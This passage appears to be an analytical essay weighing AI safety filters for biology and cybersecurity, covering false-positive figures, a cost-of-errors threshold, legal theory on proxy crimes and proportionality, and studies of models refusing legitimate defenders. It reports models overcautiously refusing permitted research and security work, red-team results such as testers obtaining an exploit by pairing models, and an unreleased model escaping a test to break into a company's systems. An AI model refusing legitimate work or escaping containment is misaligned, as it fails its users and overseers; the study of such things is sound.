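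Anthropic announced the new filter on 7 August and said that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products in its testing. Users could now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Dual-use requests still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

Anthropic said that it had moved the blocking line, which risks missing harmful requests, and that the classifier had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which does not necessarily carry that risk. The 85% figure does not show how much each change contributed.

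The company also changed its description of the 85% figure. In August, the figure referred to all biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's 1 September announcement of the next version, applied it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Since the filter still blocked professional research, the two percentages would be about the same only if elementary questions had caused nearly all of the original fallbacks. That is plausible for a product with a general audience, but a virologist would have noticed almost no change.

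The September announcement also included the change in cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users. Those users were working in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the comparison was with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic had tightened those safeguards when the model returned in July, which caused more false alarms during routine coding, so part of the improvement may only have reversed that change. The rest went further, because Anthropic also expected significantly fewer false alarms than at the original launch.

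Part of the "60% fewer false positives" that Anthropic announced came from a change in what the company allowed. Fable 5.1 could now search source code for vulnerabilities, though it still could not write exploits for them or search compiled programs, where attackers more often look. Describing this policy change as a reduction in errors makes the classifier's improvement look larger than it was.

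Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 adds that the company chose "a wider safety margin" because the new model was better at cyberattacks, although it produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A developer can set a wider margin and still block fewer harmless requests if the classifier has become better at recognising them. The system card also defines false positives as uses that the classifier is "not intended to block". That definition would exclude harmless requests that the margin catches on purpose, although the effect on the user is the same.

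Customers had been pressing for changes like these. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic therefore had both a commercial and a scientific reason to loosen the filters, so evidence about safety matters more.

The loosening continued with Fable 5.2 in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. This figure can't be combined with the 60% from September to get a total reduction, because the September figure counts interventions per session in a single product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards remain for general users, while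 organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for verified access to Mythos. According to Axios, OpenAI similarly gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models.

### Whether more harmful requests get through

These percentages don't show whether the looser filters miss more harmful requests. Suppose the old biology filter caused 1,000 fallbacks a day, ten of them for people who wanted help with a weapon. An 85% reduction would leave 150 fallbacks, which could include all ten of those or none.

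A harmful request that gets past the filter looks like ordinary traffic, so a developer has to estimate how many it misses. It can run the filter on requests that experts have already judged harmful, pay people to attack it, or search past conversations for signs of misuse. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to the model for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. In September it let eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 without any retention until a replacement system was ready, which presumably made misses harder to find among those customers.

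Anthropic reports that, at launch, Fable 5's cybersecurity filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts at an exploit-writing test. It flagged them after 27 turns on average, so the model might have done a fair amount of work before the filter stopped it. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful examples, meaning they reached the top score. That is reassuring about the kinds of request in the test, but it doesn't show whether the filter has become worse at catching other kinds.

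Anthropic also ran an automated attacker against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It could try up to 400 times per task, going back and changing its approach whenever the filter blocked it, and Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. Outside testers then attacked Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did get one by also using a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Gray Swan tried to get answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

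Together, these tests make it unlikely that the September changes opened a large gap in the cybersecurity filter. They are weaker evidence about small gaps and about ordinary use, where attackers can keep trying for longer than the 74 hours the contracted testers had.

The August announcement about biology gives no comparable figures for the share of harmful requests that the filter caught before or after the revision. Anthropic said only that the new classifier still generally triggered on them. Publishing the requests could help attackers, but the company could report both percentages for the same set while keeping it secret.

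## The argument from the cost of errors

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it knew that its biology filter would frustrate legitimate users. It defended the choice by comparing two kinds of mistake. A blocked question costs the user some time or a worse answer, whereas misuse of the model in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". Most defences of strict safeguards follow this pattern, and they need four premises:

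1. Nobody can reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
2. A missed harmful request can cost far more than a blocked harmless one.
3. A wider rule catches some harmful requests that a narrower rule would miss.
4. No cheaper measure would work as well.

Even if all four are true, they don't settle how wide the rule should be. That depends on the size of the costs.

### Deriving the threshold

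Let H be the harm from letting a harmful request through, B the benefit lost by blocking a harmless one, and p the probability that a given request is harmful. Answering the request has an expected cost of pH. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, since a block wastes something only if the request was harmless. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

pH > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p > B/(B + H).

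If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should block any request that is more likely than not to be harmful. If H, the harm from answering a harmful request, is 999 times B, the harm from blocking a harmless one, the threshold drops to a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. Of every thousand requests at that threshold, 999 are harmless, and blocking them all does no more harm than answering them all. A filter can therefore be set correctly even if nearly all the requests it blocks are harmless.

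B and H both measure the difference between what happens if the model answers and what happens if it doesn't. If a blocked question goes to a fairly good older model, the user loses only the difference in quality between the two answers, so a fallback lowers B and justifies a wider filter. Similarly, H includes only the harm that the asker could not have done with a library or a competitor's model.

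The probability also has to match how often requests are actually harmful. A classifier score of 0.001 is useful here only if about one in a thousand requests with that score is harmful. To check this, a developer would need many thousands of requests from people whose intentions it knew, and it rarely learns what anyone intended.

### A worked example

In practice a developer chooses between filters rather than judging requests one by one. In a hypothetical example, 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A narrow filter catches 90 of them and blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests, while a wide filter catches 99 and blocks 5%.

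| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Total cost if H = 1,000B | Total cost if H = 10,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100,000B | 1,000,000B |
| Narrow | 90 | about 1,000 | 11,000B | 101,000B |
| Wide | 99 | about 50,000 | 51,000B | 60,000B |

The wide filter catches nine more harmful requests than the narrow one and blocks about 49,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 5,400 for each extra catch. It is the better choice only if H is more than about 5,400 times B.

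Anyone defending a wide margin has to defend the last step outwards, not just show that the wide filter is better than no safeguard. Averages can obscure this difference. On average, the wide filter blocks about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches. If H is 1,000 times B, that is much better than having no filter. But its errors are more than four times as bad in total as those of the narrow filter, which makes the first 90 catches while blocking about 11 harmless requests for each.

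The result also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10 requests in a million were harmful instead of 100, and the filters blocked the same proportions of harmful and harmless requests, catching each extra harmful request would mean blocking about 54,000 more harmless ones.

### How well filters separate the two kinds of request

There is good evidence that current filters often fail to distinguish hazards from ordinary research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One ordinary task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom developers might. One hazardous task was to help produce an unnamed protein that could be identified as a toxin only from the attached data file.

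Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the ordinary tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the ordinary tasks more often, so in those cases blocking the same share of all the tasks at random would have caught more hazards. The test was hard because the ordinary tasks were full of alarming words and the writers of the hazardous tasks avoided them, as an attacker presumably would.

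Other results make the problem look easier to solve. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set differ only in their target, which ranges from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous organism or a toxin. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the benign requests and about 82% of the dual-use ones. *BioTIER* (2026), another set of test questions, found that most of the models best at refusing dangerous biology questions still answered more than 85% of harmless questions chosen to be close to dangerous ones.

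These models are good at recognising a dangerous subject, which is easier than recognising a dangerous person. The dual-use requests in RefusalBench kept a legitimate research purpose, so a model that refuses them has not identified an attacker, although an attacker could send the same text. The premise that nobody can tell legitimate requests from malicious ones is therefore strong for professional virology but weak for questions about a blood test, which a decent classifier can learn to allow.

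### Whether a wider rule catches more

A filter can become stricter without becoming better at stopping harm. Weidener and colleagues compared three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus model on identical requests. Refusals of benign requests rose from 32.9% with Opus 4.5 to 76.6% with Opus 4.7. Refusals of dual-use requests did not rise, because they were already at 100%. Of the 23 requests that Opus 4.7 newly refused, 21 were benign and two were of intermediate risk.

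This is a serious objection, but the test could not have detected a gain from a stricter filter. Its dual-use requests named their dangerous targets openly, and once a model refuses all of those, a stricter filter has nothing left to catch. Any benefit would have come from disguised requests, where the results from Wintermute and colleagues give the premise some support. The combinations that refused more ordinary tasks also refused more of the concealed hazards, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect).

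This kind of support is easy to get, though. Even a filter that blocked requests by the day of the week would catch more hazards if it blocked on more days. Widening a filter is worthwhile only if the share of harmful requests among those it newly blocks exceeds B/(B + H). In the invented example, that share is 9 in about 49,000, or roughly 0.02%. The argument depends on this share, but no published test of a deployed biology filter measures it.

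### What a mistake costs, and who estimates it

The usual reason for setting H far above B is that some harms are irreversible. A blocked user can reword the question, wait, or try another product, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is released. Anthropic adds that, by its own assessments, Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities available nowhere else. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

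However, blocking research can also lead to deaths. *Laws of Fear* (2005), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, criticises the precautionary principle because precautions carry risks of their own, so an instruction to avoid risk can count against every option. For example, a filter might delay a vaccine during an epidemic. B may be almost zero for a student who has a textbook and very large for a laboratory.

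Defenders can correctly reply that a single blocked answer rarely decides whether a vaccine exists. But the harm from a harmful answer that gets through needs discounting too, because one such answer rarely decides whether a weapon exists. As Wintermute and colleagues point out, a harmful project would need many exchanges with the model and feedback from a laboratory, and it would have to get past DNA order screening and the practical difficulty of making a weapon. A better reply is that honest researchers mostly lose time, because they have other routes, such as proving who they are, while an attacker who cannot pass the check may lose the capability altogether.

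How far to discount H is largely guesswork. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a blocked harmless question costs $1 and each life lost counts as $10 million. An attack that killed 51 people, just enough to meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold for deaths and injuries, would cost about $510 million. The wide filter would be worthwhile if more than about one missed harmful request in 94,000 led to an attack of this size that would not otherwise have happened. If the attack killed a million people, one in 1.8 billion would be enough. Nobody has data that could distinguish a chance of one in a billion from one in ten billion, yet the choice of filter could depend on the difference.

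At present the developer makes this guess, and its incentives could bias it in either direction. It loses revenue when it blocks a paying customer, while most of the harm from an attack would fall on strangers, so it may set H too low. But an attack traced to its model could ruin it, whereas it receives only a small part of the value of a new medicine, so it may set B too low. An outsider can't tell from these incentives alone which mistake the developer is making. Its choice of filter gives some evidence of how it weighs the two, because a developer that chose the wide filter in the example would be acting as if H were more than 5,400 times B. If it published that ratio, others could at least argue about it.

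Another approach is to limit interference with legitimate users and look for the strictest setting that stays within the limit. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) sets the limit at 20% of their requests. For two of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, no added filter could meet this limit on one set of legitimate biology questions, because the company's own safeguards already stopped about a third of the questions.

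A budget is easier to check than an estimate of H, and a regulator or a customer could set one. But whoever sets it still has to guess how large it should be. In the invented example, a 5% budget would permit the wide filter whether H was 100 times B or a million times B. Wintermute and colleagues note that the acceptable level of dual-use risk is "not fixed by nature". They suggest different standards for an assistant open to everyone and a platform that serves verified scientists.

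### Cheaper measures

The premise that no milder measure would work as well is the most likely of the four to become outdated. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier and cut fallbacks by about 85%, which suggests that much of the original breadth was unnecessary once a better classifier existed. The company can fairly answer that the better classifier did not exist at launch.

Specialised tools may eventually replace some of the blocking. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for AI agents that design changes to genomes. The system refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 1% on plans of that kind. But the plans followed fixed templates, and the result doesn't show how many dangerous plans the system would catch, because a system that approved everything would have scored the same.

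Another option is to have the model assess the biological data in a task instead of its wording. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether a task was safe, instead of performing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%. The gain is small, and it was measured on few cases because filters had already blocked so many tasks. Still, this approach might lead to a method that reduces both kinds of error, which moving a threshold cannot do.

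Together, DNA screening, identity checks and a narrower classifier might miss no more than a wide filter does and burden users much less, even if none of them matches the filter alone. A developer that relies on the fourth premise should therefore compare its filter with the best combination it could deploy, and repeat the comparison as the alternatives improve.

### A margin may be what the standard already requires

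Suppose a request has a 0.5% chance of being harmful and the formula sets the threshold for blocking at 0.1%. Whether blocking the request goes beyond the harm standard depends on the standard's wording.

If the standard forbids giving serious help to people who are making weapons, the block is stricter than the standard, because 199 out of 200 people who ask are not making weapons. If the standard instead forbids taking risks whose expected harm outweighs their expected benefit, answering would violate it, and a perfectly fair reviewer with the same information would block the request on its merits. The block would still refuse harmless people, but it would no longer be prophylactic, because the standard itself would require it.

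Many AI harm standards refer to risk, including those in the FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's framework. Under such standards, part of what developers call a safety margin is ordinary compliance under uncertainty. Only blocking requests below the risk threshold, where the best estimate supports answering, remains prophylactic. A developer may have reason to block these requests if it distrusts its own estimates or expects attackers to learn how to make their requests score low.

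The effect of narrowing a filter also depends on the standard's wording. If the standard is about outcomes, a developer that narrows its filter has changed only its own test. If it is about risk, the narrower filter may no longer meet the standard, and a regulator with power only to enforce the standard could object.

### When to decide in advance

The formula applies to each request, but someone still has to choose how much to work out before requests arrive. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow treated this choice as an investment problem. In his terms, a rule fixes the content of the law in advance, while a standard leaves some of it for a judge to settle afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to use because everyone who has to follow or apply it must work out what it requires. The more often similar cases arise, the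 stronger the case for doing that work once, at the start.

By this reasoning, a filter for everyday questions should be a rule, since the same few kinds of question keep recurring. An unusual vaccine project might arise only once, so it makes more sense to have a person review it when somebody proposes it than to work out the right answer for every such project in advance.

Kaplow also denied that rules have to be crude. A rule can draw as many distinctions as its maker is willing to work out, and a simple rule is over-inclusive largely because adding detail takes effort. When Anthropic rewrote its classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, it did that work once and every later user benefited. A developer with many users therefore can't excuse a crude filter for long by saying that all rules are imperfect.

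Sunstein's *Problems with Rules* (1995) is more doubtful about deciding in advance. Besides the familiar problems of changed circumstances and evasion, Sunstein argues that rules can hide discretion. If a company bans "virology", someone there still has to decide which training examples count as virology, and users never see those decisions. Sunstein preferred, where possible, rules that private parties can adapt among themselves, such as tradable pollution permits. That approach suits AI safeguards badly, because a market in permission to ask about toxins would give permission to whoever paid the most.

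Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and opposes most preventive laws aimed at a particular technology. He argues that lawmakers cannot gather the detailed, fast-changing knowledge they would need, that large companies shape the rules in their own favour, and that agencies find rules hard to update. He would rely mainly on general law, such as liability for injuries and fraud, which courts develop case by case.

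His argument is strong against writing a classifier's blocked topics into a statute, but weaker against a filter that its developer can revise within weeks. It also works less well for the largest harms, because courts develop liability law after somebody has been hurt, and no company could pay damages for a million deaths.

### Releasing a model sooner

Anthropic also defended its wide filter by arguing that the alternative was to delay the release for everyone by weeks or months. Programmers and writers gained from the early release, and biologists would have had only older models during a delay. The early release therefore left hardly any user worse off than waiting would have, which answers part of the complaint that the filter was unfair to biologists.

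The people it could have left worse off are the potential victims of whatever the filter missed. In the invented example, the model with the wide filter answers about 950,000 harmless requests and one harmful request in every million. Compared with nobody using the model, early release is worthwhile only if H is less than about 950,000 times B. The wide filter beats the narrow one only if H is more than 5,400 times B. The developer should therefore release the model early with the wide filter if H is between those two values, use the narrow filter if H is lower, and wait if H is higher.

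The argument also assumes that the alternative to launching with a wide filter is delaying the launch. Anthropic might have started work on the precise classifier earlier, or released the model first to biologists it had vetted. A company that expects to launch with a wide filter has less reason to do either, because it can launch before the precise classifier is finished.

By the end of November 2026 Anthropic had itself chosen to pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but argues that developers need to slow down enough to keep them very small. The pause is consistent with the company's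 decision to release Fable 5 early. A more capable model gives more help to an attacker who gets through, so H rises, and a filter that misses one harmful request in a hundred may be good enough for one model but not for the next.

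## The objection that harmless conduct is blocked

Suppose a developer correctly calculates that its filter prevents more harm than it causes. A biologist whose honest question the filter blocks can still object. She has done nothing wrong, yet she bears a burden because of a danger that other people create. The overall benefit doesn't answer her objection, because she wants to know why she in particular should bear that burden. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over the same complaint, mostly in connection with criminal law.

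### Mill's warning about prevention

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. This harm principle clearly rules out restricting people for their own good, but it is less clear whether it allows a government to restrict harmless people to prevent harm by somebody else.

Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, argue that "the harm principle" can refer to two different principles. Under the harmful conduct principle, a state has reason to criminalise conduct that itself harms or endangers others. Under the harm prevention principle, it has reason to criminalise even harmless conduct if doing so would efficiently prevent harm. For example, some people can drive safely above the legal blood alcohol limit, and a few may have taken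 tests that prove it. Only the harm prevention principle gives the state a reason to stop them. A developer that deliberately blocks harmless questions has to rely on the same principle.

Mill accepted that governments may take precautions against crime but thought this power "far more liable to be abused" than the power to punish. He wrote that almost any legitimate freedom can be represented, "and fairly too", as making some crime easier. For example, a chemistry textbook can help a poisoner, and a road map can help a getaway driver. Mill's worry therefore extends to honest officials, because they can find a real connection to crime in almost any activity.

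Mill tested the point on the sale of poisons, which people buy for useful purposes as well as for murder. He accepted warning labels but rejected a rule that every buyer must bring a doctor's certificate, because it would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain for legitimate uses. He preferred a register in which the seller writes down the buyer's name and address, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose. The entry takes an honest buyer a few minutes and provides evidence if a buyer commits murder.

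The nearest equivalent for AI is to answer the question and keep a record, as Anthropic partly does by storing Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. But a register deters only people who fear being caught, and the police usually consult it after somebody has died. That may be tolerable when a poisoner has one victim, but it is much less so when someone releases an engineered virus, because that person may do all the damage at once and may not care about being caught.

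### Restricting one person because of others

A proxy crime is an offence that punishes conduct which is barely wrongful, if at all, to target other wrongdoing that is harder to deter or prove. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2022) uses possession of burglar's tools as the standard example. Owning a crowbar harms nobody, but the offence lets the police act before a break-in and, in some places, spares prosecutors from proving what the owner intended.

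Such laws can be very broad. In 1956 an American appeals court reviewed the conviction of a man who had a sledgehammer, an axe, a hacksaw and some knotted rope in the boot of his car. The statute covered any tool that "reasonably may be employed" in a crime, unless the owner could account for it. Judge Bazelon reversed the conviction because such tools have so many lawful uses that owning them does not indicate criminal intent.

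Applied to AI safeguards, the objection runs as follows:

1. A person who asks a harmless question does no wrong and puts nobody in unreasonable danger.
2. The developer blocks the question only because other people could misuse the same answer.
3. Nobody should lose a freedom merely because of what other people might choose to do.
4. The developer therefore wrongs the person by blocking the question.

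The first two premises are true of most requests in a safety margin. One exception is a hobbyist who means well but wants to grow a pathogen in a kitchen. Duff and Marshall would compare the hobbyist to a driver who takes a blind bend on the wrong side of the road, which is dangerous even if no car is coming.

The objection depends mostly on the third premise. The legal theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch defend a version of it in a book that Ferzan reviews in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* (2013). They hold that people have a right "to be treated as separate individuals", each responsible for their own choices. On their view, the state may not criminalise what one person does just because it makes a crime by someone else more likely. The first person must be involved in the wrongdoing, for instance by advising the criminal or by supplying something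 whose core function is to do harm. *Indirect Crimes* (2013) adds that laws of this kind make our freedom to do valuable things depend on whether other people meet their moral obligations. The article treats this as a serious objection to some such laws but by no means all.

This version of the premise helps the user more than it constrains the developer. A biologist who asks how a virus enters a cell has no part in a stranger's attack, but the developer would be advising both the biologist and the stranger, so it has a reason for caution that the biologist lacks.

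Simester and von Hirsch also think that safe drivers must obey speed limits, and Ferzan disputes each of their four reasons:

| Why a safe driver must obey | Ferzan's reply |
|---|---|
| The legislature has to catch either too many people or too few | The same reasoning would justify convicting people on weaker evidence |
| Drivers misjudge how safe they are | This is no reason to punish those who judged correctly |
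| Everyone benefits from the rule, so opting out is selfish | Whether the rule should apply to these drivers is the very question at issue |
| Other drivers rely on the rule, so breaking it is dangerous | This is true of traffic but not of many other rules |

The reliance argument hardly applies to AI, because nobody's safety depends on biologists keeping quiet. The argument about shared benefits has some force, since the biologist is also safer if nobody builds a weapon, but she gives up far more for that safety than a novelist who never triggers the filter.

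The first argument, from necessity, is stronger for AI than for crime. The philosopher Douglas Husak has argued that a state must sometimes punish people who knew they were safe, because it cannot reliably tell them from people who were merely lucky. Ferzan answers that the state does not have to decide everything when it writes the law, because it can still let such people off later. A filter has no later stage, since it blocks or answers within seconds and nobody can take an answer back. But a developer can make this argument in good faith only if it gives people some way to prove beforehand that they are safe.

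Husak also proposed that more than half of the people who break an over-inclusive criminal law should be causing harm or unjustified risk. Safety margins would fall far short of this condition. A developer may be right, under the threshold formula, to block 999 harmless requests to stop one harmful one, but if a legislature made it a crime to send those requests, almost everyone convicted would have sent a harmless one.

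Duff and Marshall reject the third premise as it stands. They think people should accept reasonable burdens under regulation that protects everyone, even if their own conduct is safe. They consider exempting expert drivers who pass an advanced test, but point out that the test would itself be a burden and might let the rich buy their way out of the rules. Adding "unless you can safely exceed it" to a speed limit would be worse, because overconfident drivers would exempt themselves. Verified access is the equivalent of the advanced test, and it also burdens the people it exempts.

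Lee (2022), in *Proxy Crimes and Overcriminalization*, concludes that the whole dispute depends on when a state may demand obedience from its citizens. An AI company's customers are not its citizens, so it has to defend its filters on some other ground.

### Whether refusing a service resembles punishing someone

The company's obvious defence is that it hasn't punished anybody. A conviction condemns a person publicly and may put them in prison, whereas a blocked biologist gets an answer from an older model. Much of the case against proxy crimes is that they condemn people who do not deserve it, and that objection does not apply to a filter.

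The defence that a private company may choose its customers is weaker when a government is behind the refusal. Mill objected to bans on selling poison because of their effect on the buyer, not the seller. When US export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, users could not be given that defence. *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement from AI Village, a community of AI security specialists, argued that the ability to find and fix software flaws "is not inherently offensive" and that defenders depend on it.

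A single company's refusal can restrict people nearly as much as a ban if they have no alternative. A town's only pharmacist, for example, can stop people from getting a medicine as effectively as a law can. A few leading AI developers with similar filters could have the same effect without coordinating.

How far they have this power varies by field. In *The safety penalty*, an article from Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) judges that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have mostly caught up with the leading commercial models in reasoning. A cybersecurity engineer refused by a commercial model can therefore use an open-weight one instead. Biologists may have no such alternative if Anthropic is right that Fable 5 offers some capabilities found nowhere else.

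When a good free alternative exists, a refusal harms honest users less and also withholds less from attackers. Critics therefore can't claim that blocking the same request both seriously harms users and does nothing to stop attackers. A developer also can't defend a filter by saying that users can go elsewhere without admitting that attackers can too.

### Testing a refusal for proportionality

When a restriction affects people who may have done nothing wrong, courts in many countries ask whether it is proportionate. To be proportionate, a restriction must be suitable (it helps to achieve its aim), necessary (no less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim) and not excessive (its burdens do not outweigh its benefits).

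Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, propose applying these tests to online platforms that block AI agents, which are programs that browse, compare prices or buy things for a user. They reason that a private body with power over other people's lawful conduct should restrict it only when needed and as little as possible. A platform would need evidence of a concrete risk, such as past incidents or safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to happen, so it would not have to wait for the harm. Speculation or a wish to protect its competitive position would not justify a block.

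Pattison and colleagues start from things a user is already entitled to do, such as reading an account they pay for, and argue that the user may have an agent do them instead. Extending the proposal to AI developers takes a further step, because nobody starts out entitled to a model's help. But people are entitled to repair their own software, and a developer with enough power over the tools can make that much harder.

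techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a test case. In November 2026, a senior product engineer asked Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he or she was working on. It found an oversight that one line of code would fix, but when the engineer went ahead, the safeguards blocked the work. Applying for an exemption required waiting several business days, submitting an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. The engineer switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw, helped to fix it and checked the repair.

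The block narrowly passes the **suitability** test, which requires only some contribution to the aim. A thief with a stolen copy of the code could send the same request as its owner, so blocking it might slow some attacks. GLM 5.3 did the whole job, which suggests that the block withheld little from anyone willing to switch models, but not every attacker will switch.

Blocking the repair was unnecessary, because a narrower rule could have allowed it and still blocked exploits. Claude had already identified the flaw, which is the part an attacker would have found useful, but the owner still needed the repair.

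It is unclear from the post which request triggered the block, which matters because engineers sometimes need exploits too. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on AI refusals in cybersecurity, cites Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group. Anley says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. An apparent flaw may be unreachable, and a fix may not close the route an attacker would use.

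For exploits, the developer needs more information about the user. It could ask for proof that the user controls the service, perhaps by having them place a file on the service's server, as website owners already do to obtain security certificates. A thief with only a copy of the code would fail this check, but someone who had already broken into the server might pass.

The developer could also consider what the answer would do. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rating requests on five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how technically complex the task is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. A one-line repair would presumably rate low for harm and high for defensive benefit, whoever was asking, so blocking it probably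 fails the necessity test. Blocking the exploit might pass if the developer had no quick way to check who controlled the service.

The burden on this engineer looks excessive. Waiting several days would have left the flaw open, and the product's customers, who had no say in the choice of AI tool, would have shared the risk. Withholding help had little benefit, because the flaw was simple and a freely available model could handle it. Every over-inclusive rule produces some bad results, so one such result doesn't prove the rule wrong, but to defend it the developer would have to show that engineers in this position are rare or that the same rule stops serious attacks elsewhere.

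### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement of such refusals. It covers 2,390 single-question conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from an authorised defender.

| Conversations | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
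| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| With GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| With Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| About making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| About analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| About assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| About responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| About analysing logs | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They were also more likely to refuse students who said that they were authorised (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers removed those statements and kept the tasks the same, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statements seem to have caused some of the refusals. This is understandable, because attackers make the same claims, but it means that honest users can't overcome a refusal by explaining that they are authorised.

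These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers counted refusals with software that searched for certain phrases, including warnings that something "could be misused", so a helpful answer with a warning could count as a refusal. In a check of 200 responses, the software classed 50% as refusals, while human readers classed 35% as refusals. Some requests also looked dangerous out of context, such as one from a student who wanted a tool to try default passwords on every web application on a network.

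The three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. But some newer systems refused many of the ordinary biology tasks that Wintermute and colleagues gave them, so the general problem remains. Both studies count refusals, but neither measures the hours people lost or the work they abandoned, which the proportionality test requires.

### Whether safeguards hamper the wrong people

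Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals hurt defenders more than attackers, who can use tools without safeguards. Bianco makes the same argument, partly based on their study. Attackers can pick a model that rarely refuses, or remove the safety training from one that refuses more often. Most defenders work for organisations that rely on commercial models, and they lose time during an attack whenever one refuses.

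Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commercial model that Hugging Face normally used refused to help investigate. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the model that helped the engineer, and the change delayed its response. Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting such models is its business, but a hospital probably could not.

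This is good evidence that a refusal can do harm when defenders most need help, but it doesn't establish that safeguards help attackers overall. Campbell and colleagues measured refusals only for defenders, and a filter could block defenders more often than attackers and still hinder attackers more. A skilled defender can usually do the refused work by hand, while an unskilled attacker may have to give up.

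Verified access ought to shift the balance back towards defenders. But according to InternetUA, people in the industry complain that even after verification, models answer a request in full one day and refuse it the next. Security teams can't build emergency procedures around such an unpredictable tool, though they could plan around a firm rule.

### Whether users move to models without safeguards

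The engineer and Hugging Face both ended up using open-weight models, and they may be typical. Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, said in InternetUA that strict policies push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models, which they can run without anyone's approval. If many users leave, the developer prevents less harm than it thinks. It also can no longer monitor their conversations, which now take place on somebody else's computer.

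Some people move work off commercial models for reasons other than refusals. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, a company that deals in software vulnerabilities, says his team uses commercial models mainly for taking programs apart to see how they work. The team searches for flaws and writes exploits on its own machines to keep the material there. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so Crowdfense would have reason to keep it private even if commercial models never refused.

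Developers can also reasonably reply that attackers who leave for a weaker open model get less capable help. And a rival's willingness to supply dangerous help is by itself a poor reason to supply it, since every supplier could say the same of the others. The reply gets weaker as open models catch up, because the developer then avoids contributing to harm itself but doesn't protect many people, while honest users still have harmless requests blocked.

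Judging how serious displacement is requires knowing what share of blocked users switch and whether attackers switch more readily than everyone else. Bianco recommends that security teams record how often models refuse them and keep a substitute ready. Those records could show what share of users switch. It is much harder to learn whether attackers switch more readily, because they do not report where they went.

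### Margins on top of margins

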